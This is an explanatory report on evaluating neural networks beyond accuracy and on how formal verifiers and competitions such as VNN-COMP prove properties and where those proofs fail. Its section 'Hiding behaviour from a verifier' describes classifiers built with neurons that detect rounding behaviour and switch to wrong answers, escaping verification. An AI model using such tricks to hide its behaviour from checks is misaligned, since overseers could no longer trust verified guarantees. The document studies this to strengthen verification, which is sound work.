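Accuracy does not measure how predictable a model's errors are. A model that fails on all blue squares can have the same score as one that fails at random, but people can work around only the first. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) concludes from earlier experiments that an accurate AI can make a team perform worse if people cannot predict its behaviour. Local robustness helps only a little, because a driver relying on a sign classifier would need to know which kinds of sign it misreads, and a set of local proofs might not reveal a pattern the driver could recognise.

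Bansal and colleagues designed the game so that nobody could become an expert at the task. But a doctor can sometimes use medical knowledge to spot a model's mistake without having learned when the model tends to err, so it is less clear how much predictability matters in skilled work. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### Consistency across updates

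Bansal and colleagues also proposed a compatibility score for updates. It is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors on the cases in the test.

They illustrate the problem with a doctor who uses a model to predict which patients will return to hospital. The model is right for 95% of patients, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly ones. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but adds errors on elderly patients. If there are 1,000 patients, and all 20 of the new model's errors are on patients the old model got right, the compatibility score is 930/950, or about 98%. The score would be the same if all 20 errors fell among 200 elderly patients, but the model would then be wrong for one in ten of the patients whose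 predictions the doctor is least likely to question.

An update can therefore be harmful even if its overall score is high. Bansal and colleagues address this with a stricter definition. An update is "locally compatible" with a user if, on the inputs where that user trusts the old model, the new model gets right everything the old one did. To check this, developers must know when users trust the model, which they cannot learn from the model alone.

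Ordinary retraining does little to preserve the answers a model already gets right. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The new models were better at distinguishing cases where these events happened from cases where they did not, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases the old models had got right. Few routine updates involve such a large increase in data, so these figures may overstate the usual problem.

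Developers can make an updated model less likely to fail on examples the old model got right by adding a penalty for those errors during training. In the experiments, a moderate penalty preserved more of the old model's right answers with little loss of performance, while a heavy one could reduce performance much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to individual users.

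Cabrera and colleagues found a company whose speech-training software relied on Google to turn speech into text, until an update stopped the service from detecting filler words such as "um". Many customers might welcome a cleaner transcript, but this software needed the filler words, so the company switched to Amazon.

Accuracy and robustness each describe a single version of a model. A formal property could compare two versions by requiring the new model to be right on every input in a stated set that the old model got right. Checking this requires an oracle that identifies the correct answers. A property that only required both versions to give the same answer wouldn't need an oracle, but it would also require the new sign classifier to repeat the old one's errors, such as labelling the muddy 30 sign "50".

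### Errors weighted by harm

People also care about which errors a model makes. Habibullah and Horkoff's interviewees warned that false negatives, such as missed cases of a disease, can be dangerous. One person interviewed by Cabrera and colleagues had clients who needed different balances between missed cases and false alarms. Managers, however, often judged the model by a single score.

Plain accuracy counts every error equally. If a sign classifier reads a 30 sign as "50", the car may speed, while the opposite mistake makes it drive too slowly, which is usually less dangerous. A weighted score can reflect this by multiplying the number of each kind of error by a weight for how serious it is. One of Côté and colleagues' interviewees suggested going further and training models directly on what matters to the business, such as a trading system's profit, but had not tried it.

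Standard local robustness also doesn't distinguish harmful mistakes from harmless ones, because it forbids any change of answer. Engineers can write a narrower property, for example that the classifier must not return a higher limit for any image close to a given photograph of a 30 speed-limit sign. This fits the general form that verifiers handle, but it covers only the dangerous mistakes that engineers have named. Someone still has to decide how dangerous each mistake is, and drivers, carmakers and pedestrians may disagree.

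### Knowing when not to answer

A person can take over a doubtful case only if the model flags it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) distinguishes two qualities that a model's confidence scores should have. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. It has metacognitive sensitivity if its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

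A model can be calibrated without being sensitive. If a classifier is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, developers can often improve calibration after training, but to improve sensitivity they usually have to change the model's design or training.

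In safety-critical systems, engineers often add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the model in operation and flags unreliable behaviour. Half of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees had trouble defining what the monitor should measure. They were unsure how confidence relates to correctness, and therefore how much confidence to require. Suppliers sometimes kept the model's inner workings secret, and the computers in cars had little spare capacity. One interviewee said that a monitor can also reject correct detections, which makes the system less useful.

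Users can sometimes judge an answer if they have something to compare it with. One of Côté and colleagues' interviewees built a tool that predicted house prices and showed each prediction next to the prices of similar houses for sale. The buyer could then decide whether to believe the prediction, even though the tool did not explain how the model calculated it.

An ordinary accuracy score ignores confidence, so it cannot show whether a model reports low confidence when it should. The weaker form of global robustness that Athavale and colleagues verify accounts for confidence but does not require confident answers to be right. A more useful property would require low confidence on every image the model cannot reliably classify, but engineers would have to define those images before they could state the property.

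## How formal verifiers prove properties of neural networks

Formal verifiers usually check properties that cover infinitely many inputs, so they cannot test each input separately. Instead, they calculate with whole ranges of inputs, and the main tools differ in how accurately they track what each layer does to a range.

### Why verification becomes a search

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results with a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. One very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

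ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The rest of a simple network is linear. If engineers knew the sign of the number entering each ReLU, they could replace the network with one linear function, and standard methods would quickly find its largest and smallest values. But the signs can change with the network's input, and n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. The networks for ACAS Xu, the software that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

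Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one can be extremely hard. The proof shows how to build networks that evaluate logical formulas. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any formula of this kind has a solution, which nobody knows how to do.

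This result concerns the worst case. Over a small set of inputs, many neurons have totals that are always positive or always negative. The verifier needs to consider both cases only for the remaining neurons, which researchers call unstable.

### One question, three methods

Consider a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that the output y is at most 1.5. The network outputs the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. A verifier has to prove this from the network's weights.

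Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, calculates a lower and upper bound for each quantity. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns something between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the property, because 2 is more than 1.5. The upper bound is too high because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent. They could both return 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

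A more accurate method places a straight line above each ReLU. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example, this gives

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out and the sum is 1. So y is at most 1, which proves the property.

The verifier can also split the inputs at x = 0. When x is 0 or more, the second ReLU returns 0 and y equals x. When x is negative, the first ReLU returns 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1. This proves the property without any estimates, but every further unstable ReLU can double the number of cases.

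No sound method could have proved that y is at most 0.9, since x = 1 is a counterexample. Some of the tools described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) therefore search for a counterexample before attempting a proof.

### Constraint solvers

Constraint solvers also split cases, but are designed to avoid most of the splits. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, translates the network and the opposite of the property into equations and inequalities, then searches for values that satisfy them all. In the example, it would search for an x between −1 and 1 that makes y greater than 1.5. Any such x is a counterexample, and if Reluplex establishes that none exists, the property holds.

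Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a ReLU into its positive and negative cases only after five repairs have failed to resolve it. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often needed to split only about 10% of the ReLUs. They also tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about these networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, and the best of the other solvers solved three.

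Newer solvers search more efficiently. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how Marabou 2.0 adds up the disagreements across all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron states that cannot occur and skips every later case containing them.

The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Its implementation uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Running time limits the size of network that constraint solvers can handle, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

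### Abstract interpretation and reachable sets

Other tools start from the set of inputs and compute, layer by layer, a shape that contains every output the network could produce from them. If every point in the shape satisfies the property, the property holds. Researchers call this abstract interpretation or reachability analysis, depending on which field they come from. PyRAT, an abstract interpretation tool developed mainly at the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, both rely on shapes called zonotopes.

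A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions. Athavale and colleagues describe it as the set of all points reachable from the centre by moving along each direction by any amount between −1 and 1. In the example, x itself can be the amount moved along the first direction. The verifier then writes

ReLU(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25a
ReLU(−x) = 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25b

where a and b are unknown numbers between −1 and 1 that allow for the error in replacing each ReLU with a line. The x terms cancel again, so y = 0.5 + 0.25a + 0.25b, which lies between 0 and 1. This proves the property.

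A zonotope analysis is sound but incomplete. Each unstable neuron adds an error term, and in a deep network these terms can make the final shape too large for the analysis to prove anything. When this happens, PyRAT and CORA divide the problem into smaller parts and analyse each one. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which add linear constraints on how far points can move along each direction. These constraints let it split a set exactly where a neuron's total changes sign and follow both pieces. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) warn in *NNV3* that this exact analysis can become unmanageable because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. NNV can use a larger, approximate set instead. For networks too big even for that, it can test samples,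 which gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof.

Reachable sets are useful for controllers, whose decisions affect the inputs they receive next. CORA can combine a network with a model of a car, calculate where the car might be over a period of time, and so check whether it keeps a safe distance. This check is closer to what regulators ask about than a property of the network alone, although the result also depends on the model of the car.

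NNV can also allow for small changes in a network's weights, which engineers often round to save memory when they deploy the network. Tumlin and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits and let every weight in one layer vary by as much as rounding to 8 bits could change it. NNV proved that the classification stayed safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. NNV doesn't yet model rounding in the deployed network's calculations.

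### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful tools in the 2026 competition apply the straight-line method to whole networks and split cases where the lines are not accurate enough. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with one line above and one below, until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the original inputs. This preserves cancellations like the one in the example.

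The tool has a choice of lower line, because any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU. A second small network shows why the choice matters:

w = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose x again lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that w is at most 0.6. The largest value w reaches is 0.5, so this is true. The network subtracts its second ReLU, so an upper bound on w needs a lower line for that ReLU. With a slope of 0, the bound is (x + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1. With a slope of 1/4, it is

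(x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

No other slope gives a lower maximum, so these lines cannot prove the property. The α in the tool's name refers to the slopes, which the tool adjusts automatically to tighten the bounds.

A single split is enough to complete the proof. When x is negative, both ReLUs return 0, so w is 0. When x is positive, the first ReLU returns x, and a slope of 1/2 for the second gives

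w ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The second ReLU is still unstable in this half, but its lower line is now accurate enough. Branch and bound repeats this process, splitting again only where the bounds are still too loose. The β in the name refers to extra variables that build the effect of each split into the bounds, so the tool needn't solve a separate optimisation problem for every part. A graphics processor (GPU) can then handle thousands of parts at once.

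Without splitting, α,β-CROWN is sound but incomplete. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that exact answers are possible when the network, the input set and the property all consist of linear pieces, as they do for ReLU networks and the properties described so far. Branch and bound can reach these answers given enough time and memory.

These methods can also prove properties other than robustness. Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to prove that a small part of an image classifier gives almost the same outputs as the whole classifier for every input in a stated region. They joined the part and the whole into one larger network and used the tool to bound the difference between the two outputs.

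### Verifying larger networks

The number of parameters (weights and constants) in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 2026 competition included VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the properties for it allow only a single pixel to change, which may leave few neurons unstable. The competition's vision transformers, which use a newer and more complicated design, have only about 70,000 parameters. The team that proposed them had cut them to two or three layers because full-sized ones are so difficult to verify.

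Memory is another limit, since tools based on bound propagation normally keep all their data on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both the weights and the matrices that describe the bounds between two GPUs, which roughly halved the memory each one needed. The bounds remained sound but became looser as networks got deeper. For one six-layer network, they differed from the single-GPU bounds by more than 700, which would make them useless for most purposes.

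Their other method divides only the stored weights between GPUs and reassembles each layer's weights when the calculation uses them. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on networks with wide layers. But the method hardly reduced memory once the tool started splitting cases. For one small network, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the adjustable slopes about 1.5 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes between GPUs.

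Proofs about language models still cover only parts of the models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for individual attention layers of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, but not for its final output. Attention layers combine information from different parts of a text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies CORA to language models, explains that verifiers for large networks usually give incomplete results because exact verification is so hard.

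### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu's developers first stored its advice in a lookup table, which listed the best action for each combination of measurements. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It takes five inputs:

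- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft in feet
- θ, the direction of the other aircraft, in radians from straight ahead
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading relative to one's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

The network scores five actions: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The action with the lowest score becomes the advice.

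Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks, one more than in Cordeiro and colleagues' account. The third is the rule against advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In symbols:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

The formula covers far fewer encounters than the rule stated in words. At these speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second. The formula excludes the same encounter at 2,000 feet or with a slower aircraft. The condition on ψ covers only headings slightly to one side of head-on, because the corresponding angles on the other side are negative. A regulator who read only the words would probably assume a much wider guarantee.

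Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, in a total of just under eight hours. Tools are now much faster. In the 2026 competition, three of them settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. Ladner and colleagues report that the tested property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

A counterexample can mean that the network is wrong or that the property is too strict, and people have to decide which. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the property turned out to be too strict. The behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The eighth property exposed a real error, an input for which a network's output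 did not match the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would correct it.

Engineers could write these properties because ranges for five physical measurements are enough to describe a situation that a pilot would recognise. The lookup table also gave them a reference for what the networks should do. Its designers had calculated the advice by balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The table has a finite number of entries, but the networks also give advice for every value in between, and a proof can rule out unexpected advice there.

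The ten properties concern only the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether following that advice would prevent collisions, which is what passengers and regulators care about most.

### From measurements to images

A self-driving car's camera also produces numbers, but each one gives only the brightness of one colour at one point. A pedestrian can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size, and may be partly hidden by a parked car, so ranges of pixel values cannot define "pedestrian", just as they cannot define a muddy road sign. Engineers also have no equivalent of the lookup table, only photographs that people have labelled.

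Researchers therefore usually verify local robustness instead. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a simplified object detector that takes small colour images of 8,112 values each. The detector passes if it still finds the same object in at least one place, however the pixels change within a stated limit.

Another benchmark partly restores the physical meaning by joining two networks. The first is trained to draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second to estimate the distance from the picture. The combined network has five inputs: the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Engineers can then specify that the estimate must stay close to the requested distance. But the proof covers only scenes that the first network can draw, and some of those may not show a vehicle at the requested distance. The proof also does not rule out errors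 on real photographs unlike any of those scenes.

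## What verifiers prove in competitions, and how far the proofs can be trusted

Since 2020, developers of formal verifiers have entered their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organisers run the tools on a shared set of problems, so the competition is a good record of which properties researchers check and which networks the tools can handle. Tools sometimes contradict each other, which also exposes wrong answers.

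### Rules and scoring

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related problems, such as 100 problems about the same image classifier, each using a different photograph. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

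A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. It scores nothing if it reaches no conclusion in time. If a tool guessed and was right with probability p, its average score per instance would be

10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above 93.75%. The penalty deters blind guessing, but a tool that gave one wrong answer in 20 would still gain by answering. Engineers who certify aircraft would need a far lower error rate.

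The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counts as much as one with 1,080.

Nobody knows the right answer for most instances beforehand. When one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see whether it violates the property. A false proof earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample, so the competition's count of wrong answers is only a minimum.

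### What the benchmarks check

The table sorts the 25 benchmarks by the main property they test.

| Main property | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | 10 | An image classifier keeps its answer under small pixel changes or camera movements |
| Error bounds and monotonicity | 4 | A network that estimates the size of a database query's result gives a larger output for a larger input |
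| Operating rules and physical limits | 2 | ACAS Xu follows its collision-avoidance rules; predicted settings for a power grid respect its voltage limits |
| Safety or stability of a control loop | 2 | A drone's controller keeps it stable |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | 4 | Logic puzzles, encoded as networks, with known answers |
| No description available | 3 | A malware classifier |

Some benchmarks mix several types of property. The aerospace company Collins proposed one for a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last. The benchmark covers local robustness, monotonicity, and rules that link ranges of sensor readings to ranges of remaining life.

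The two control benchmarks cover much larger regions than the local ones. In one, cersyve, the tool must prove that a system starting from any state in a bounded space stays within its safety limits. This is feasible partly because two to six numbers describe the whole state.

The 2026 competition kept all 25 benchmarks and added five, according to Ladner and colleagues. The new ones include an adaptive cruise controller, a monotonicity benchmark for ACAS Xu, and a set of image classifiers trained to be easier to verify.

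The robustness benchmarks address two of the demands in laws and standards, that a model work under disturbance and that it resist attack, but only for small changes. The ACAS Xu rules and the control benchmarks concern the safety of a whole vehicle. None of the 22 described benchmarks from 2025 tests whether a model treats groups fairly, reports low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, hands over safely to a person, or keeps its correct answers after an update.

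Human override and representative data could never become benchmarks of this kind, because they depend on more than the trained model. A fairness benchmark is technically possible, since at least one competing tool, NNV, can already check a form of fairness. The competition lacks one because no one has proposed it.

### What a solved instance means

The winner in 2025, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, or 95%. This track contains the 16 benchmarks that at least half the participating teams voted for. An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample showing that the network violates it. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,493 instances and found a counterexample in the other 1,082, or 42% of those it solved.

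One benchmark uses classifiers of German road signs, similar to the one in the muddy-sign example. Each of its 45 instances limits how much any pixel can change, with limits from 1 to 15, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 43 instances and proved none robust. The classifiers labelled 82% to 96% of ordinary test images correctly. Unusually, they restrict most weights to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, so other designs might do better.

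The vision transformers are nearly the reverse case, with many proofs about inaccurate models. The permitted change is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 125 of 200 instances, but the two networks correctly classify only about 60% and 62% of unaltered images, and proving robustness for every image would not change that.

The figure of 125 out of 200 is also a poor measure of how robust these networks are, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, first removed images for which an attack found a counterexample and images that a simple method could prove robust. The remaining cases test how well tools handle difficult proofs.

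Another benchmark concerns an indoor robot that recognises objects while its camera moves. The tools do very well on it, and PyRAT settled all 100 instances. But the movements are as small as 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, much less than a robot's camera moves when the robot drives across a room.

These movements may be so small because of how the instances describe them. Each instance sets a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, which also allows many images that no camera movement could produce. A larger movement would widen all these ranges and make the property much harder to prove.

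Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate as the guarantees get stronger. Ladner and colleagues report results for some of the best such classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. With a permitted change of 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. With a change of 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly and was certified on 35.5%. Someone who needs the right answer on ordinary images might reasonably prefer a more accurate network with no certificate.

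### Who chooses the benchmarks

The people who build verifiers largely decide what the competition tests. They vote on the benchmarks, and teams that develop verifiers proposed 13 of the 22 benchmarks described. Seven came from the α,β-CROWN team, one of them jointly with other researchers. Some proposers simplified their problems to suit the tools. For example, one database system switches between several networks as it runs, which verifiers did not support, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. The results therefore probably overstate how well the tools would handle problems taken directly from industry.

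The organisers say they aim to compare tools fairly and objectively, and a problem that most tools could not read would contribute little to that comparison. They also limit the power of the vote, since a single vote gets a benchmark into the extended track, and in 2025 every proposal received at least one. On the VNN-COMP website, they invite outsiders to propose "important real-world problems".

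Many proposers also try to make the problems harder. One benchmark, Relusplitter, was proposed on the grounds that many existing instances were too easy or too hard to tell modern tools apart. It adds unstable neurons to a network without changing the network's behaviour, which makes the network harder to verify. In 2026 one of the organisers entered a deliberately minimal tool, SuperSimple, partly to identify benchmarks that had become too easy. It came ninth out of 13.

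These are good reasons for a contest between tools. But regulators and users have no vote on the benchmarks, so the choice is weak evidence of what they need.

### Networks inside control loops

A related event, ARCH-COMP, tests whether a whole system stays safe when a network controls it. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how CORA, CROWN-Reach (which extends α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach performed on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The organisers do not rank the four tools and acknowledge that compromises over the benchmarks may favour some of them.

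One benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. The car travels at about 30 metres per second, between 79 and 100 metres behind another car that suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the distance between them must satisfy

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × v,

where v is the speed of the following car. At 30 metres per second, the required distance is 52 metres.

The proof covers a narrow case. The car in front slows at about 2 metres per second squared, a third of the deceleration that UN Regulation 157 assumes for an automated car when another vehicle cuts in. After five seconds, the car in front would still be travelling at about 23 metres per second. The proof also assumes that the controller receives exact distances and speeds.

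The VerticalCAS benchmark, a relative of ACAS Xu, tests whether a network's advice keeps two approaching aircraft apart, not only whether each piece of advice follows a rule. Every second, the network advises one pilot to climb, descend or do neither. The benchmark also models the pilot's response, since a pilot can comply by accelerating at different rates. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Katz and colleagues had left this kind of question open when they verified ACAS Xu.

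Tools can differ in the system they analyse. A real digital controller reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. The current version of immrax instead models the controller as responding continuously, so its proofs apply to a system slightly different from the real one.

CORA first runs random simulations, but small numerical errors can make a simulation show a violation that would not occur. Before reporting a failure, CORA therefore recalculates any run that appears unsafe, using sets that must contain the true result.

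### Wrong answers

Kaulen and colleagues counted wrong answers in 2025 in two ways. The exact check accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property when the organisers run it on their own computer. The tolerant check also accepts a counterexample that falls short of violating the property by at most 0.000001. The figures below are for the regular track and include some cases where a tool did not supply a valid counterexample.

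| Tool | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, tolerant check |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox's errors are unsurprising because it only samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive answers as unsound but high-confidence. The other six tools are formal verifiers, and four of them gave at least two wrong answers under the tolerant check.

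Under the exact check, 30 false proofs still earned points in 2025 on SoundnessBench, a benchmark that the α,β-CROWN team built to catch such proofs. All 50 instances that year had a hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in every instance, but NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18.

A similar conflict arose on a benchmark of 200 instances for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. NNV reported proofs for 190 instances and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 received both answers. The exact check still credited both tools in full. Under the tolerant check, NNV's score on this benchmark fell from 100, the best of any tool, to 0. Its developers say that on larger networks it can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the contradictions.

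### Counterexamples that depend on the computer

The organisers introduced the tolerant check because they had found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier competitions. The results differed because of rounding. If a classifier gives "30" and "50" almost the same score for an image, a tiny rounding difference can decide which sign it returns.

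A tolerance changes the property being checked. One tool might correctly prove that the score for "30" is always higher, while another finds an image where it is higher by only 0.0000005. With the tolerance, that image would count as a counterexample and the correct proof as an error. Some of the answers marked wrong in the right-hand column could therefore be correct proofs, although those on SoundnessBench are not.

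Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the stated set, and the organisers run it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that reported a proof keep theirs. Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues accept this as a compromise because any definition of a valid counterexample in such cases depends on the software and hardware.

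Such near-ties matter little to a driver if the car treats a sign with two almost equal scores as doubtful. Rounding is a more serious problem if someone designs a network to exploit it.

### Hiding behaviour from a verifier

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could give, including the effects of rounding. They show that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

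The difference arises because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. In the common 64-bit number format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, the number 2⁵³ and the number −2⁵³. Two possible orders give different results:

(1 + 1 + … + 1) + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ = 512
2⁵³ + 1 + 1 + … + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

In the second line, each 1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it. In practice, the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of images the network handles at once. The order can also vary from one run to the next when many parts of a processor work in parallel.

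Szász and colleagues proved that if a deployed program might add its numbers in any order, there are inputs and an order of calculation for which a verifier using interval arithmetic computes an interval that does not contain every possible output. They proved the same for a zonotope method, and showed that bound propagation reduces to interval arithmetic in the simple sums they studied. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would only describe the exact network more accurately.

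They then built networks that exploit the gap by adding neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. The added neurons detect how the computer is calculating and change the classifier's answers under certain conditions. One version was right on 98.11% of test images when it calculated with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another version, tested with the same graphics processor and software throughout, was right on 0.11% of images when it handled them one at a time and 98.11% when it handled them in groups of ten.

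Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them detected the easiest attack based on the order of additions, but all missed the hardest one and the attack based on number format.

The hardest attack did not take effect in any of the eight computing environments tested, so it shows a weakness in the verifiers more than a practical danger. An honest developer is also unlikely to create such neurons by accident. The risk is greater for a carmaker or regulator that verifies a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

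Engineers could close the gap by fixing the order, precision and rounding of every calculation in the deployed system, and making the verifier follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network too. Fixing these details might be realistic for an aircraft's computer, but much less so for a service that runs on whatever hardware is available.

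### Verifying the program itself

Another approach is to verify the program that will run, using tools designed for ordinary software. These tools can reason about rounding because they analyse the program's number formats. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 C programs. The programs ranged from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the researchers knew in advance whether each one met its specification.

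One test concerns SoftSign, an activation function:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

SoftSign(x) never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit arithmetic. For example, the 32-bit result is 0.9375 when x is 15, but 0.93749994 when x is about 15.000003. A verifier that analysed only the mathematical function would prove a property that the program violates.

On average, the software verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, gave a wrong one for 3%, and reached no conclusion for the rest. About one in five of their definite answers was therefore wrong. Manino and colleagues found that the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

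Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the team published an earlier version of the test set. But engineers still have to choose between tools that can handle whole networks and tools that analyse the arithmetic the hardware actually performs. So when a network moves to new hardware, the repeat checks that EASA and the draft ISO/IEC standard call for will depend mainly on testing.

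### Checking the proofs and the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. In 2026 a late error in a new tool called Agate made its counterexamples invalid. The runner-up that year was vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its success suggests that AI can now produce a competitive verifier quickly. This makes it more important to be able to trust an answer without trusting the code that produced it.

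Unlike a counterexample, a bare report that a property holds gives other people nothing to check. Some verifiers therefore also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check step by step. Kaulen and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

The proofs can be very long, partly because a verifier's search records many facts that turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) shows how to remove them. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification itself took 7% to 20% longer.

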